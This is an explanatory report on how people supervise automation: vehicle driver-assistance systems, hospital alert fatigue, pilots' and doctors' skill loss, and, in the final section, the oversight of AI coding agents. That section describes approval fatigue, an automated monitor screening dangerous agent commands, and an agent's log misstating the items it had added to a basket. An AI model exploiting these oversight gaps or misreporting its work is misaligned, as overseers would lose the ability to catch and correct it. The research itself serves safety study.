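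A report that a system was "engaged" can therefore describe very different events. In San Antonio, the automation failed to respond to a stopped car and the driver was barely watching. In Katy, the driver overrode the automation. In Florida and Arizona, other vehicles hit Teslas that had stopped for unknown reasons. To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know what the sensors detected, what the car and driver each did, which warnings sounded, and whether an attentive driver would have had time to respond.

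The Katy finding does not rule out software faults in other crashes. Determining the cause of each one requires the same kinds of evidence, and Tesla's redacted filings omit most of it.

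## Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospital software often monitors patients and orders automatically, alerting a clinician only when it detects a possible danger. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record and displays an alert if it finds an allergy, an interaction or an excessive dose. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a heart rate or oxygen level leaves its set range. This spares clinicians from watching continuously for rare events, but they still have to decide whether each alert matters. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving many that were false or unimportant.

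PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from a US government patient safety site, cites a hospital where the monitors on 66 intensive care beds generated more than 2 million alerts in a month. It gives the rate as 187 warnings per patient per day, or about one every eight minutes. That figure probably counts only audible alarms, because 2 million alerts a month would be about 1,000 per bed per day.

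### Why accurate detectors give mostly false alarms

The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on how common the danger is, as well as on how good the detector is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without it who trigger one. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition.

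Suppose a detector catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags only 5% of other patients. Among 10,000 patients, it would produce these results:

| Prevalence | Real cases | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but when 1% of patients have the condition, more than five in six alerts are false.

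Clinicians notice how often alerts matter. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) suggest that clinicians may respond by probability matching, acting on an alert about as often as it has proved worthwhile. A clinician who couldn't tell which alerts were real and acted on 15% of those in the middle row would help only about 14 of the 100 patients with the condition.

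### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an obvious target for automated warnings. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. A 2021 study at the University of Michigan found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and generated alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it partly detected infections doctors already suspected.

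Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before onset:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | False positive rate | PPV |
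|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

Oregon's false positive rate was three times MetroHealth's, but its alerts were more often correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

The new model outperformed the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old model's PPV was only 7% to 14%. The new model's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics or tests that suggested they suspected sepsis, so the alerts could have been useful. But the study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. It also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because those patients developed sepsis in the first hour, before the blood count the model needs was available.

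These PPVs count each patient once, so they understate the number of interruptions. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

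Studies of three rivals to Epic's sepsis model, COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch, have generally reported better discrimination between patients with and without sepsis. Because the studies were separate, they do not establish how the systems would compare on the same patients. Wong and colleagues regard a high alert burden as a limitation of all sepsis prediction models. Hospitals have also been slow to replace the weakest model, Epic's first version, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

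### When ignoring an alert is right

Clinicians override most medication alerts, meaning they dismiss the warning and continue with the order. A 2020 review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates between 46% and 96%. Across the studies, expert reviewers judged 29% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. For example, a doctor may override a drug interaction alert because they know the patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

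A high override rate alone does not show that clinicians are careless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 7.3% of 382 alerts reviewed at one hospital were clinically relevant. The researchers deliberately chose types of alert that doctors often overrode, so this figure does not describe alerts in general.

A more useful measure is the share of all alerts that clinicians wrongly dismiss. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* describes a study of 1,718 outpatient prescribers in the Boston area, who overrode 52% of alerts. About 53% of the overrides were appropriate, so the prescribers wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all alerts. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined kidney-related alerts, apparently in the same group. Prescribers overrode 78% of these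 alerts, and 29% of a sample of those overrides were appropriate. If the sample was representative, they wrongly dismissed more than half of the kidney alerts.

Most wrong overrides probably do no lasting damage, because the patient tolerates the drug or someone else catches the mistake, but some do. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient whose records listed the wrong dose of digoxin, a heart drug, when she moved to a rehabilitation facility. The pharmacist there received a warning that the order exceeded the maximum daily dose, overrode it and did not call the doctor. A nurse then gave her ten times the intended dose, and the patient died. PSNet also cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that linked more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not responding properly to alarms from patient monitors.

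Nobody has a reliable count of cases in which a missed alert led to harm. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, pointed out in an interview with PSNet that when someone misses an alert after seeing 57 others that day, few people would classify the harm as caused by technology.

### Repetition or workload

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Both kinds went to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013.

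The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats (the same reminder about the same patient in the same year). The number of patients or visits a clinician had each year made no detectable difference.

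Six reminders were introduced during the study, so the researchers could see whether responses declined as the reminders became familiar. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came in later had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

Repeated alerts seem to matter mainly when they add no new information. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert for a patient overrode 99.9% of its repeats. That may be sensible, since the reason for dismissing an alert often still applies months later.

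If extra reminders cause the drop in acceptance, adding them can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit. At six per visit, the 30% reduction for each extra reminder would lower acceptance to about 7%, and the clinician would act on about 0.4 reminders per visit instead of 0.6.

The link may not be causal, because patients with complicated illnesses trigger more reminders and give clinicians more good reasons to decline them. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which a simple overload theory would not predict. The study also does not rule out an effect of workload, because it measured how many patients clinicians saw in a year, which does not show how rushed they were when an alert appeared.

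The evidence against desensitisation comes from only six reminders, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence linking lower acceptance to too many alerts per visit and uninformative repeats is stronger than the evidence linking it to familiarity alone.

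### The overdose at UCSF

In July 2013, Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare immune disease, entered UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He was due to take one 160 mg tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, but received 38½ tablets.

The mistake came from a unit of measurement. Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that a pharmacist had asked the doctor to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg. The system kept the original order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so when the doctor typed 160, it multiplied that number by Garcia's weight. According to O'Reilly's *The Patient*, a chapter of Wachter's book on the case, Garcia weighed about 85 pounds (38.6 kg), so the order came to roughly 6,170 mg.

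The doctor dismissed the system's overdose alert. Her colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet. Hospital rules required a pharmacist to approve every order, but the pharmacist also dismissed an alert, and a robot then packed the tablets.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was working on an unfamiliar ward. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode instead, and the scan confirmed the dose. She wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme. Garcia's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had reason not to object.

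He later complained of anxiety and feeling "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours after taking the pills, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, cites the volume of alerts in defense of the two people who dismissed them. UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000, and the design gave them little help in deciding which ones mattered. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor one, so an alert about a 38-fold overdose did not stand out.

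Alert fatigue explains the doctor's and pharmacist's actions better than the nurse's. Levitt, the nurse, had noticed that something was odd but deferred to the computer. This is automation bias, which also affected the radiologists who followed wrong AI ratings. The barcode scan also offered less protection than it seemed to, because it could show that the tablets matched the order but not that the order was right. Each later check relied on the same mistaken entry, and the only independent evidence was the size of the pile of pills.

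Wachter told UCSF in *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and he does not conclude that hospitals should go back to paper.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to remove useless alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. If they override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. Reducing interruptions is still worthwhile, but a lower override rate does not prove that people are catching more errors.

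Hospitals also need a way to identify useless alerts. Wachter suggests removing those that people click out of every time, and eventually using data to suppress alerts that clinicians always dismiss in similar circumstances. But prescribers dismissed most of the kidney alerts and were usually wrong to do so, and software that learned from those clicks would hide warnings that patients needed. Someone therefore has to review a sample of overrides before the hospital removes or suppresses an alert.

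Tiering gives more prominent warnings for the most dangerous errors and keeps alerts about minor ones from interrupting clinicians. This directly addresses the problem in the UCSF case, but there is little evidence that it works. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, found that tiering, compulsory explanations for overrides and machine-learning filters had each proved feasible only in single-site studies.

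Asking for explanations may add little if a standard answer is one click away. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* examined 93,010 alerts that 73 pharmacists overrode in the last three months of 2024. For 89% of them, the pharmacist clicked "Clinician Reviewed". Pharmacists wrote a reason for only 1.2% of the overridden drug interaction alerts, even though all of those alerts concerned severe interactions.

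A hard stop prevents the clinician from continuing without outside approval. In a trial with nearly 2,000 prescribers, a hard stop blocked orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic that Garcia took. Prescribers abandoned the order after 57% of the hard stops, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients. *Safer Prescribing Still Elusive*, from The People's Pharmacy, reports that some patients went up to three days without crucial medication. Hard stops are therefore better suited to orders that are almost never justified, such as a 38-fold overdose, than to drug combinations that some patients need.

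Alerts can also be more specific to the patient. PSNet suggests showing warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys only for patients at high risk. Better targeting does not guarantee a better response, because the kidney alerts that prescribers wrongly dismissed already used the patient's kidney function. Timing may be part of the problem. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart to do something else.

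Combining measurements is more promising because it can remove false alarms without hiding real ones. In Wachter's example, a heart monitor can misread a child brushing their teeth in intensive care as a pulse of 200. If the child's blood pressure has not changed, that reading is physiologically impossible, and a system that compared the two measurements could withhold the alarm.

Without better information of this kind, a hospital can reduce false alerts only by demanding stronger evidence before each one, which means missing more real cases. Whether this helps depends on how clinicians respond:

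real cases acted on = real cases × sensitivity × response rate

Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 real cases and clinicians act on half of its alerts, so 45 patients get help. A stricter threshold that catches only 75 cases would help more patients if clinicians acted on more than 60% of the alerts. At 70%, it would help about 52. But 25 patients would trigger no alert, up from 10. Staff who rely on alerts may also be less likely to notice those patients themselves, as happened with Skitka's students when their aid gave no warning.

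Software companies also have a legal incentive to keep alerts. PSNet notes that developers have been reluctant to remove them for fear of liability if a patient is harmed without a warning. Keeping too many alerts carries less legal risk for the company because any resulting harm usually looks like the clinician's mistake.

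## Loss of the skill to intervene

A supervisor may understand a problem in time and still be unable to do the machine's work by hand, either because the skill has decayed from disuse or because the supervisor never learned it. A decayed skill calls for refresher practice, while a supervisor who never learned the skill needs full training. Slow re-entry can look similar, as when a driver steers unsteadily for half a minute after a long automated stretch, but it passes quickly and can affect someone who drives well every day.

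### Pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had trained thoroughly on basic instruments early in their careers, but only two still practised flying on them at least sometimes. None practised navigating without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along a stored route.

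| Task without the automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course while arriving, flying by hand | 1 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned speed while arriving, flying by hand | 7 of 48 (4 of 48 on autopilot) |
| Tune a navigation beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
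| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. Their navigation was much worse, and only one of the 16 avoided all the navigation errors the researchers described. They could still operate the old equipment, but they often failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail. Pilots nearly always noticed something was wrong, but often did not follow up. When an altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, as on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, and half did so at least four times.

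Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, so the study cannot measure how much their skills had declined. Mengelkoch and colleagues had made a before-and-after comparison in 1971, when they trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at thinking tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

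Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can preserve these thinking skills by closely following what the automation does. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). But mind-wandering may have caused errors at the time without having eroded any skill.

In 2013 the FAA told airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and handle unreliable airspeed readings. FAA guidance from 2022 recommends regular opportunities for manual flying but is not binding.

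### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported what could be a much faster loss of skill. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

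The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

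The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382 (including those with AI), because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they could not rule out haste. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could happen if those centres' earlier results had been unusually good by chance.

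The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, down from 28.4% before they had it, although AI has raised the rate by about 8 percentage points in randomised trials. A change in patients or working conditions could have lowered the later rates both with and without AI.

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. That would mean they looked less carefully, and they might recover from that much faster than from losing the skill. Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

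Later research has not confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
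| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the researchers were measuring their unaided work, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) counts against that explanation. At a centre that installed AI in half of its examination units, detection without AI did not decline over three years, while AI remained in use. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cautions that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors in both later studies may also have improved with experience, which could hide a small loss of skill. Still, the Polish result alone is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skill.

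### Learning with AI help

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, which ran the experiment, those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test a skill that anyone supervising a coding agent needs, the ability to tell that code is wrong and why.

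Participants' scores seemed to depend on how they used the AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who delegated the coding scored below 40%. But the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more capable or interested to begin with.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a school mathematics trial in which Bastani and colleagues decided which kind of help roughly 1,000 students received. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. Another version gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that such restrictions reduced the disadvantage, which suggests that delegation itself causes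 some of the harm.

People who perform poorly after using AI may have learned less to begin with, rather than forgotten more. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) asked 55 computing students to write short programs using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better programs (89% against 69%) but remembered less immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the gap came from the original session. However, the memory test included details of the students' own programs, which someone can forget while still knowing how to program.

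People may also give up sooner once AI help is gone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants worked through fraction problems with ChatGPT and others worked alone. Those who had used ChatGPT were less persistent and did worse on later problems without it. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persist than a supervisor facing a dangerous fault.

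Other research has found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay task scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used it asked for help understanding the topic. The gains faded for the 9% who mainly had it do the work.

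The students in that experiment all had the same amount of time, so those with AI could spend more time reading. The tests also measured knowledge of a topic rather than the ability to perform a task, which a supervisor needs. But trainees can learn practical skills with AI too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later detected adenomas in 35.5% of unaided examinations, compared with 30.3% for conventionally trained doctors. Each group had only three doctors, so differences in individual ability could explain the result. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who had practised stitching with AI guidance also did better than others when working without it.

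In both cases, trainees still carried out the procedure themselves while the AI pointed something out. Someone who delegates a whole programming task gets much less practice. AI is therefore most likely to prevent learning when it replaces the work that would have taught the skill.

### When manually trained supervisors retire

The pilots Casner and colleagues studied could still fly by hand because they had learned the skill thoroughly before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines reduce this early training. A new pilot who never reaches the same standard has no well-learned skill to retain.

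Bainbridge worried about plants that rely on former manual operators. Automation may remove the junior work through which their successors would have learned. Suppose a department has 20 manually trained supervisors, two of them retire each year, and every replacement has only ever worked with the machine. After five years, half the team will have no manual experience, and after ten, nobody will have any.

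Normal performance figures may not reveal this loss of skill, because the machine keeps doing most of the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption mostly show how people use skills they already have, and provide little evidence about whether the next generation is acquiring them. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. An employer could check whether new staff are acquiring these skills by testing them without AI, preferably while experienced colleagues are still there to teach them.

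### What to practise and how often

Supervisors need to stay ready for tasks they may almost never perform. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers face the same difficulty with tasks that may never arise for real in their careers.

The 1971 experiment suggests that pilots need to practise thinking tasks more often than every four months, but can go longer without practising well-learned hand-eye skills. It did not test shorter gaps, so it does not establish how soon thinking skills begin to decline. According to Casner and colleagues, US rules let pilots go almost two years without flying before they lose the right to fly by sight without passengers, and six months before they lose the right to fly on instruments. Even the six-month limit is longer than the four-month gap after which the 1971 pilots had declined.

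Practice also has to cover the skills that people forget. Eleven of the 16 airline pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep up their skills, but left on the flight director, which shows them how to steer. Casner and colleagues think this probably does too little to maintain their ability to read the instruments, and it gives them no practice navigating without the computer.

Rehearsing the same few emergencies may not help much either. Pilots who said their regular training included practice with puzzling instruments did no better with the three failures than those who said it did not. The comparison is small, but it supports training with varied, unexpected faults. Some of this training may need only a desktop simulator rather than a full-motion one, since Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that desktop simulators can maintain thinking skills.

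Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and record performance with and without it separately. The Polish centres did something close to the first, since nearly half of the examinations analysed after they introduced AI were done without it. If the fall in detection was real, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on what they missed.

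Separate records can reveal a problem across a hospital but are a poor test of one doctor. A hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations by that doctor before the change and another 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. Regularly testing doctors on recorded examinations with known growths would show much sooner whether their skill had declined, although they may look more carefully when they know they are being tested.

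Patients examined with the AI turned off may be more likely to leave with an undetected growth. Simulated practice avoids this risk. For trainees, the results of the school mathematics trial support using AI that gives hints rather than answers. Employers could also require trainees to pass a test without AI before they start delegating work to it, though none of these experiments tested that rule.

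## Supervising AI agents

Programmers can miss an AI agent's mistakes even in code they could have written themselves, because the agent works faster than anyone can follow and its output usually looks plausible. Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million agent actions, and nearly half were in software engineering.

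### Ways to supervise an agent

| Method | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Reads and edits the agent's plan before work starts | The plan may leave out the dangerous detail |
| Permission prompts | Approves or refuses each action | There are many prompts, and most are harmless |
| Watching | Follows the work and interrupts if necessary | The agent keeps acting while the person reads |
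| Reviewing finished work | Checks the result | This is too late for actions that nobody can undo |

Many products combine these methods. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its users can edit the plan, take over the browser at any time and check a final summary, and they must approve irreversible actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files, unless the user had switched the prompts off.

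In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made roughly 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Decisions about how to do a task include which commands to run, and some commands can destroy a database.

### More output than anyone can read

In those sessions, each instruction led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for reading prose, the user would need

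2,400 words ÷ 240 words per minute = 10 minutes

According to Anthropic's February figures, the agent typically worked for only about 45 seconds before stopping. An agent that writes 2,400 words in that time is writing 13 times as fast as the user can read. This ratio is rough because it combines an average with a median. It may understate the gap, because code takes longer to read than prose and the user may also need to see the files the agent consulted.

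Some instructions lead to more than 100 actions. At the same 240 words per action, the output of 100 actions would take an hour and 40 minutes to read. Approving them at 15 seconds each would take 25 minutes, and the agent would have to wait for each approval. A user who spends two minutes on each instruction can read a fifth of the average output and has to guess which parts are important.

Checking an agent's work thoroughly can take more time than the agent saves. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Such a bank has a strong incentive to check less.

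### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. As with overridden hospital alerts, these rates alone do not show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

To find out whether people would notice an AI agent asking permission to run a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated screen, a separate AI model that judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the screen missed, so using both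 would have blocked 943.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that repeated approval made them less attentive, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, so they might have been less careful than they would be with their own data. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so subtlety cannot explain why so many people approved them.

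According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Those sessions lacked the human approval that a safety argument might rely on.

### Code that looks fine

Reviewing finished code should be easier than judging a stream of prompts, because reviewers can take as long as they need. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programmers do it. The study began with interviews of 12 regular AI users, some of whom did not realise they had stopped checking until something visibly went wrong.

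They then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. Each round included one task of each kind:

- The agent wrote correct code.
- The agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automated tests.
- The agent's code failed the tests visibly, and a comment explained the problem.

The order varied between participants. The researchers warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

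In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but the defective version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they were right.

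Few of the misses came from not checking at all:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind. The biggest drop was from the number of tasks in which participants checked anything to the number in which they made a relevant check. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its own code.

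Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They checked equally often in both rounds but recognised more defects in the second. Feedback or practice may have helped, but their effects cannot be separated because every participant received feedback.

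Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly.

This comparison is weak because the 9% comes from six people and the 50% from 12, and the two groups did not face all the same tasks. If the extra care had only worn off, success should have returned to about the overall rate of 39%, not fallen to 9%, so chance or differences between the groups may explain much of the gap. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

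Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% is not a general estimate of how well programmers review code. Real reviewers may take more care when the stakes are higher. They may also do worse if defects are rarer than in these tasks, a third of which contained a silent defect, because people miss more failures when failures are rare.

### Reviewing other work

Better displays have not solved the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A test this small could have failed to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

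In earlier studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One participant believed the agent's log entry about adding three items to a shopping basket, although the basket contained only two. An agent's log is poor evidence when the agent is mistaken about what it has done.

In field data, users mostly correct the agent after it has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction) and objected to the result after 46%. Objecting afterwards is good enough for draft code, but it cannot stop an agent from deleting a database.

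Baumann and colleagues found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users could not rely on it to ask for help. Anthropic had reported that the agent asked more often, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues studied a smaller group of early adopters, which may explain some of the difference.

Reviewers also miss security flaws. When agents wrote at least 99% of the code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that weak review caused the gap.

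### Complacency or a better way to supervise

Experienced users manually approve fewer of an agent's actions but interrupt it more often. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

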